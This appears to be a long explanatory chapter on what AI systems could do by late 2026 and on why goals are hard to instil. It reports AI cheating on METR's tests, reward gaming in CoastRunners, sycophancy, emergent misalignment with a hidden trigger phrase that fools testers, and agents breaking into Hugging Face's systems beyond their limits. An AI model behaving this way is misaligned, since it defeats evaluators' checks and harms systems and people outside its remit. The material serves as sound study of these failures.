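Models can also learn people's faulty habits of reasoning. Consider the argument "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; so hens are birds." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. People accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency in several large language models. Those models are now old, and models that reason at length before answering may well avoid such simple mistakes, but the result shows that pretraining can pass on bad reasoning as well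 as false facts.

Reinforcement learning can correct human errors or add to them, depending on where the score comes from. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that five AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. This was partly because the models were trained on human ratings, and people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view to a correct one. In Go, the rules of the game determine the score, so players' mistaken beliefs about a position don't affect it.

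## What general-purpose systems can and cannot do in late 2026

Reinforcement learning and testing both work best where a computer can check the result, as it can in Go. Most of the evidence about what present AI can do therefore comes from problems with checkable answers, and general-purpose systems now match or beat skilled people on many of them. These systems are weaker at work that takes judgement, a body, or months of experience in one job. Such work is hard to score, so researchers know less about how much weaker the systems are.

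### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs. People can solve all the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles.

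GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its move. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, much like the person in Turing's thought experiment who forgets everything after each step and has to rely on her note. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

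Memory raised Astra's scores more than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's kind of harness, well above its best score in the standard one. It also worked faster and used about half as many tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

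The standard score is the fair one for comparing companies, while the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with its maker's software. Mixing them is a mistake. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

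With the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison isn't biased in Astra's favor. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. It calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed-ended and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Few situations outside games are like that. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2, and he mentions very positive reactions to another new model, Gemini Neon.

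### How long a task can be

A game of this kind is short. METR measures how difficulty grows with the length of a task, using well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes an average of their successful times. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

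p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the system's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a chance of four in five.

A system's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a k of about 0.8, and the same curve would put its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows how much shorter a task has to be before people can leave the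 system to do it unchecked.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. A system that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with the last group.

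The horizons have grown very quickly. In January, when the best measured model had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

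METR now warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the figures for how long people take are more often guesses when the tasks are long. Plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from about 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

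Cheating makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to pass in ways the task did not allow, and its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

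METR (2026) considers none of these a robust measurement. The long rise from minutes to many hours is too large for such problems to explain, but the latest points on the chart can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Reliability on real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin reviews the differences METR itself lists. A computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes do lasting damage. He concludes that METR's chart gives almost no information about when AI might replace office workers. That is too strong. A system that could not do tidy tasks would hardly manage untidy ones, so results on tidy tasks give an upper estimate of what AI can do in untidy work.

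Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the horizons on METR's chart may be too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, covers the company's own research tasks and its agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents fail half the time is therefore perhaps two or three hours, well below METR's horizons.

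The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

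The gap is wider at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach this level only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this difference arises because METR times skilled newcomers, whereas a researcher who knows the project may need a tenth as long, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. But Naam finds that this can't explain all of the difference. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

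General-purpose systems are still unreliable on long tasks, but they are improving, and researchers can measure their reliability. The rate of improvement differs between tests and daily use.

### Using a computer like an office worker

Much office work consists of clicking through programs designed for people. Xie and colleagues (2024) built OSWorld to test whether AI systems can do this work, with 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting on a real desktop. The system sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model then available completed about 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human figure.

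On OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor, it matters whether a percentage counts requirements met or tasks completed. Suppose each task has ten requirements, such as a correct total, the correct file name, and an email sent to the right person. A system that meets nine of the ten on every task earns 90% in partial credit but completes 0% of the tasks. Another that finishes nine out of ten tasks perfectly and gets nowhere on the tenth scores 90% on both measures. An employer could use the second system with some checking. With the first, someone would have to find the error in every piece of work, which would be too late if the error was an email already sent to the wrong customer.

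OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best model for computer use, but that claim compares it only with other models. Whether Astra can replace a person at a desk depends on how often it completes whole tasks and what it does when it fails. Completion rates are also rising, but scores that give partial credit make systems look closer to replacing a person than they are.

### Open-ended research

Some research skills, such as choosing a question worth asking, can't be checked automatically in the way that a program can be checked by running tests on it. METR added tasks that call for such skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to judge. In another, they scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated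 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. The staff who judged the tests were specialists with their own ideas of a good test, so the standard was high, and most people would have failed it too.

AI can be compared with people more exactly on research that has a score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate, based partly on interviews, that each further 1% of speed takes people about 16 hours of work and costs around $2,500. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from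 a record set in March 2026. People would be expected to gain about 4% for that amount. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 1% and 1.5%. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that were confirmed when checked.

Only two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were better value than people over any meaningful range of spending, and even the best result held only up to about $3,300. The project's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal, though he praised one from GPT-5.5. All these models are older than Astra, and models went from no progress to some in about a year.

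At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's investigators there saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. AI is clearly getting better at the engineering side of research. There is no good measure yet of its judgement about what to work on, since the best available method is to ask a handful of experts, who may disagree. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, but those results don't measure this judgement, because someone else picked the problems and a proof is either valid or not.

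### Physical skill

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but had nothing like a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Moving feels easy to us because we evolved to do it well, while algebra feels hard because we have to do it with parts of the brain that evolved for something else.

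Another reason is that people have written a great deal about folding shirts, but almost nobody has recorded the forces on their fingertips while doing it. A language model can therefore give good instructions for a job that no robot does well. AlphaZero practised by playing millions of games in a few days. A robot could practise that much, that quickly, only in simulation, and simulated cloth doesn't behave quite like real cloth.

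In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained robots to do 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The teams could use 10,000 demonstrations in which people did the tasks by controlling the simulated robot, so the robot was physically capable of them. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

This gap is shrinking too. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting dishes in the sink and wiping up spills in homes that were not in its training data. Specialised systems have gone further at one physical skill, driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars drive only in areas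 it has prepared for, but the result is still good evidence that machines can learn to act in the physical world.

### Learning on the job, and from how much

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it starts each job as it started the last, whereas someone who has worked in an office for six months knows which client complains and which spreadsheet is wrong. Software can keep notes for the model, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much good record-keeping can add. But notes are a limited substitute for practice, just as reading a colleague's notes on negotiating is not enough to make someone a good negotiator.

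Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. Newer systems have better notes, but the tests described here can't show whether these systems improve at a job over months, because ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game and METR deliberately chooses self-contained tasks that are fair to a newcomer. METR compares its times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. This weakness matters a great deal to employers and is among the most poorly measured.

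The amount of training data is easier to quantify. Children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt and colleagues (2023). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair because the child also learns from sight, sound and touch and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and because the model learns dozens of languages and much of medicine and law.

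Part of the gap comes from how developers train models. Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in which no model could learn from more than 100 million words. On some tests the winners beat models trained on trillions. But the winners were trained on the same text many times, and the tests mostly covered grammar and simple language tasks, so this is no evidence that anyone could train an Astra on as few words as a child hears. Companies with plenty of text have also had little reason to try.

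Astra used few actions in unfamiliar games, so a model may need a vast amount of data to acquire its general knowledge but very little to learn something new with it. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account what a system started with, so needing so much data at first would count against the model, and learning from little data afterwards would count in its favour.

### Do current models already have general intelligence?

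Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), all at the University of California San Diego, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that this evidence is enough to show that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field, and say that intelligence need not work as it does in people.

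Erika Johnson, in a summary for the university, sets out the tiers of evidence that they use.

| Tier | What it includes | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since very few people meet it |

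For the first tier, they can point to an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in typed conversation. Their broader argument is that we should judge models by the standard we apply to other people. We credit people with intelligence based on what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and often on weaker evidence than we now have for models.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that the cases of people and language models are alike. We don't fully know how people produce intelligent behaviour, and we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case. We do know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. To show otherwise, one would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't explain.

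But "predicting tokens" describes what training rewards, not how a particular model solves a particular problem. Bergen, one of the four, concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Anything that science had explained would also fail Vannacci's test. A complete theory of the brain would account for everything a person does, but we wouldn't conclude from it that people had never been intelligent.

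The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised another objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He argued that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could do any task by keyboard without being intelligent. So behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, and it is reasonable to consider how a system came to behave as it does. This is persuasive as a point about the concept of intelligence. It bears less on present models, which have far too few weights to store a reply to each possible input. Like Searle's Chinese room, the argument also leaves open how well a machine can perform.

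Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the argument. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but they dismiss the objection that models have no body as biased towards humans. They cite Stephen Hawking, whose mind was unimpaired when he could barely move. But if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, a system that can't do it lacks one of the abilities included in their definition. Will Conner added that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never acted unprompted.

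They also answer the complaint that these systems need too much data, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is right if intelligence is what a system can do now, but it sets aside Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. Much of the dispute is similarly about definitions, because changing the definition changes the conclusion even when the evidence stays the same.

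| General intelligence as | Verdict on present systems |
|---|---|
| Competence across many fields, like an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Present, if their expert tier is the right standard |
| Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Shown in one family of games, not in general |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 |
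| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No, since agents fail at more than half of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Being able to learn to beat people at anything they do (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No, with housework as one clear exception |

Two people may therefore agree about every test result in this section and still disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived or is far off. The individual results are more useful than either verdict for deciding whether to rely on a system for a particular job.

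### Limits of present systems, or of AI?

An argument that one of these failures is a limit of AI itself would have to cover every possible program, as the halting theorem does. No such argument exists for any of these failures. The closest is a theorem about learning human behaviour from examples, but it depends on a premise about human behaviour that nobody has established.

There is direct evidence that several of these failures are not inherent to AI. Weak memory from one step to the next looked like a serious flaw on ARC-AGI-3 until a different harness largely removed it. Waymo's cars show that a program can learn at least one demanding physical skill. Heavy data use is a feature of how companies now train models, and children prove that some physical system can learn language from much less. Showing that no computer could do the same would require a further argument, of the kind Penrose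 attempted.

Judgement in open-ended research is the ability whose progress is least certain. It may improve along with other abilities, as the small gains on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest. But reinforcement learning requires a score, and it may take years to tell whether a research question was well chosen. By then, the model that chose it is out of date. This delay is an obstacle to one method of training, and people face it too. They learn such judgement slowly, from a few projects of their own and a lot of advice, and no current training method quite reproduces that process.

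## Giving a system a task and giving it a goal

To train a system to do a task, developers need a way to tell good work from bad. That is often hard, and it is especially hard for research questions whose value takes years to become clear. If "any purpose" means any goal a system might pursue, developers face a further difficulty, because a system can do well in training without having the goal they meant to give it.

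### What a trainable task needs

Suppose a city wants a system to forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. The developers need a measurable objective, such as the average gap between forecast and actual demand. They also need some years of data on past demand, with the weather and date, and feedback on whether each forecast was right, which the city's meters supply within a day.

A task that involves acting usually needs a simulator as well. Records of past drone landings show what happened when pilots braked at a certain height, but not what would have happened if they had braked later. In a simulator, a program can test later braking, even if that means crashing the simulated drone a million times.

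General-purpose models loosen these requirements somewhat. A language model can draft a decent wedding speech without having been trained specifically to write them, because its pretraining data contained many. To make it much better at speeches, though, its developers would need a way to score them.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold's task was to predict the shapes of proteins, and its developers started with most of what they needed. Biologists had already measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which can take months or years of laboratory work. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained a network on this public collection.

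The network outputs a position in space for each atom (apart from hydrogen), so a computer can immediately compare its answer with the measured shape. A common measure of error is

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

where each d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions, after the computer has laid one shape over the other as closely as possible. If three atoms are off by 1, 1 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the error is √(18/3), or about 2.4. AlphaFold's training used a different formula, but that one also gives partial credit, so the training program could tell a slightly better prediction from a slightly worse one.

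Besides the 100,000 measured shapes, the team gave the network the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these sequences contain clues about which parts lie close together. The team also built some geometry into the network's design, such as the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. They then had a trained network predict the shapes of about 350,000 further sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured shapes. This made the new network considerably more accurate.

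An independent test also existed already. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and ask research groups to predict them, so nobody can succeed by memorising answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and 2024. Predictions for most of these proteins are probably already as close to the measurements as measurement error allows.

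### Advice on long-term policy

Suppose a government asks whether to raise the retirement age from 65 to 68. No formula defines a good answer, because people disagree about how much a year of leisure in old age is worth compared with lower taxes for the young.

Even if everyone agreed to judge policies by economic growth alone, the feedback would be slow and noisy. Suppose a policy raises growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, while other causes make growth vary by about 2 points from year to year. The average over n years then has a random error of about 2/√n points, so it would take 400 years for the effect to be twice as large as the error. Trying the policy in 40 countries for ten years would give as much evidence, but only if the countries were alike and their economies didn't affect one another. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, could learn from millions of games in three days.

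A simulator would not solve the problem, because someone would have to program it with assumptions about how workers and employers respond to a later retirement age, and those assumptions are much of what the government wants advice about. A system that practised in the simulator would learn which policies do well if the assumptions are true. The developers could instead ask experts to rate the advice, but this would reward the system for saying whatever the experts find convincing. Training on ratings of this kind has already led AI assistants to give up correct answers when a user objects.

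Parts of a policy adviser's job are easier to check. A system can practise forecasting next year's unemployment or the cost of a new benefit, and its developers will know within a year or two how far off it was. Forecasting well makes an adviser more useful, but a good record over one year is weak evidence about the next thirty, and no forecast can settle what a government should value.

### Will AI master whatever is easy to check?

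The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this kind of contrast into a general rule. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and others are the reverse. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei claims that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions, which separate the two cases above quite sharply.

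| Wei's condition | Shape of a protein | Retirement age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, the measured shape | No |
| Checking an answer takes seconds | Yes, once a laboratory has measured the shape | No, it takes decades |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | No, a country can try only one retirement age at a time |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, within the error of the measurement | No, other events swamp the effect |
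| It is easy to rank answers from better to worse | Yes | Only roughly |

Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that tasks that are hard to check rarely become benchmarks. The record therefore contains few of them to compare with tasks that are easy to check.

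RNA provides a better test. Like a protein, an RNA molecule is a chain that folds into a shape, and CASP has scored RNA predictions similarly since 2022. In the 2024 round, 65 groups took part, and there were 42 targets involving RNA or DNA. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions were generally poor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8. Human experts led all the top groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, did no better than traditional methods.

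They think the main reason is probably that biologists have measured far fewer RNA shapes than protein shapes, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* supports the first explanation. It compared several systems and found that most of their successes were with RNAs that resembled ones whose shapes were already known.

New RNAs and new proteins both have to be measured before anyone can check a prediction about them. Wei could therefore reply that RNA predictions are not really easy to check, but the same would be true of protein predictions. The two problems differ mostly in how many checked answers already exist. In Go, the rules provide a checked result for every game a program plays, whereas in biology each result takes a laboratory a great deal of time. A task can therefore be easy to check and still have too few answers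 to learn from.

The words "possible to solve" also make Wei's claim hard to refute with a counterexample. For example, the prime factors of a very large number are easy to check, but nobody has a fast way to find them. If AI never finds one, Wei can say that the problem was not possible to solve. Factoring also fails his fifth condition, because you can't tell from a wrong factor how close it was. He notes that developers can often work around this by averaging results over many problems, but averaging doesn't help when every attempt fails.

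AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, provided that there are enough checked answers and partial success earns some reward. This helps explain why the same model can prove a hard theorem and give mediocre advice. People can also make a task easier to check. A programmer can write thorough tests so that any later version of a program can be checked in seconds, and the biologists who measured proteins did something similar without having AI in mind.

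### The orthogonality thesis

A developer can check a finished task, but a goal also has to guide a system through situations nobody has thought of. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the best-known claim about which goals are possible. According to his orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from graphs with two axes at right angles, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

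Bostrom uses "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

His argument depends on the difference between means and ends. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and that skill can serve any end. For example, if a programmer reverses the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search will find ways to lose. The same is true of knowledge, since a doctor and a poisoner can use the same textbook.

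One objection to the thesis is that some knowledge changes what people want, so an intelligent enough agent would learn that cruelty is wrong and stop being cruel. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override what it had learned, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring the relevant beliefs.

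Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from being reasonable in a fuller sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

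### Would an intelligent system think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which they call instrumental, but deny it for general intelligence, the kind people have. Someone brought up to believe that the point of life is to count grains of sand could think about this, decide it was a mistake and do something else. A machine more intelligent than people in every respect should be able to do the same.

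Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Warnings about AI often feature a game-playing computer that realises it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that to realise this, the computer must be able to think about more than the board. They see no reason why a computer that can do that couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

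Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a system could reflect on its goal. But comparing that goal with another requires a standard, and the system's standard is its current goal. Suppose a system's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and it considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It will compare the two options by how many paperclips each leads to, and will usually keep its current goal.

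There are exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the system adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did. The system would then change its goal, but only for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström makes a similar point about moral statements, such as the claim that killing everyone is bad even if nothing else changes. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false, and a very intelligent system would be good at rejecting false statements. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the system could accept the statement and still have no reason to care.

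Häggström thinks reflection would make every intelligent system moral only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent system can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

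His reply is convincing for a system with one clear goal, but it isn't obvious that trained systems will have one. Häggström suggests that people are easy to talk into new goals partly because they don't know exactly what they want. A machine with vague or conflicting aims might be open to change too. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, pointed out to him that reflection could then lead to any of several stable goals, depending on where a system started. Developers would then have less choice of goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, but still no guarantee that a system's reflections would end in a goal they liked.

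### Why a possible goal may be hard to instil

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, argues that people slide from this modest claim to a much stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair, but the thesis is not a reason for optimism either. Bostrom writes in a footnote that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent would not necessarily find it easy to give it a particular goal.

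Developers train current models instead of coding them, so they cannot write the goal into the program. They can only reward behaviour and hope that the system learns the goal they intended. One way this goes wrong is specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it went round in circles knocking them over. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. On average it still scored about 20% more than human players.

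The training worked, since the program became very good at earning points. The designers had assumed that points would go with racing, as they do for most people who play. Once they saw the burning boat, they could change the reward. Correcting the reward is much harder when a system writes software or gives financial advice, because bad work can look like good work. Better models don't necessarily game their scores less, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows.

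### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that nobody was scoring. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a strange case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

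On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity and gave dangerous suggestions to a user who was merely bored. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer estimate of how widespread the misalignment was.

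The researchers also trained models on altered versions of the data. Secure code had no such effect, and the same flawed code had little effect when the user had asked for it to use in a computer security class. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it, and the model may have generalised from this to a broadly malicious character. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought it safe.

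Nobody would train a commercial assistant on such data on purpose, and even the damaged model answered most questions normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm that the effect is broad but uneven. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and on the questions used to test for misalignment. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and did less damage elsewhere. A developer who adapts a model to one purpose therefore can't rely on testing it for that purpose alone.

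### How far developers have got

Alignment is the general problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run and thinks the fundamental difficulty is that models encounter situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

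He describes two main methods and a weakness of each. In one, developers reward a model during reinforcement learning for following a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not try to trick people into helping them, but they ignored other limits that their training was meant to teach them.

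Alternatively, developers can build on what a model has learned about good behaviour from its pretraining data. Pachocki worries that heavy training on very hard objectives can undo the effect. The model may still produce thoughts that sound principled but distort them to justify whatever achieves the objective, much as people do when they want something badly enough.

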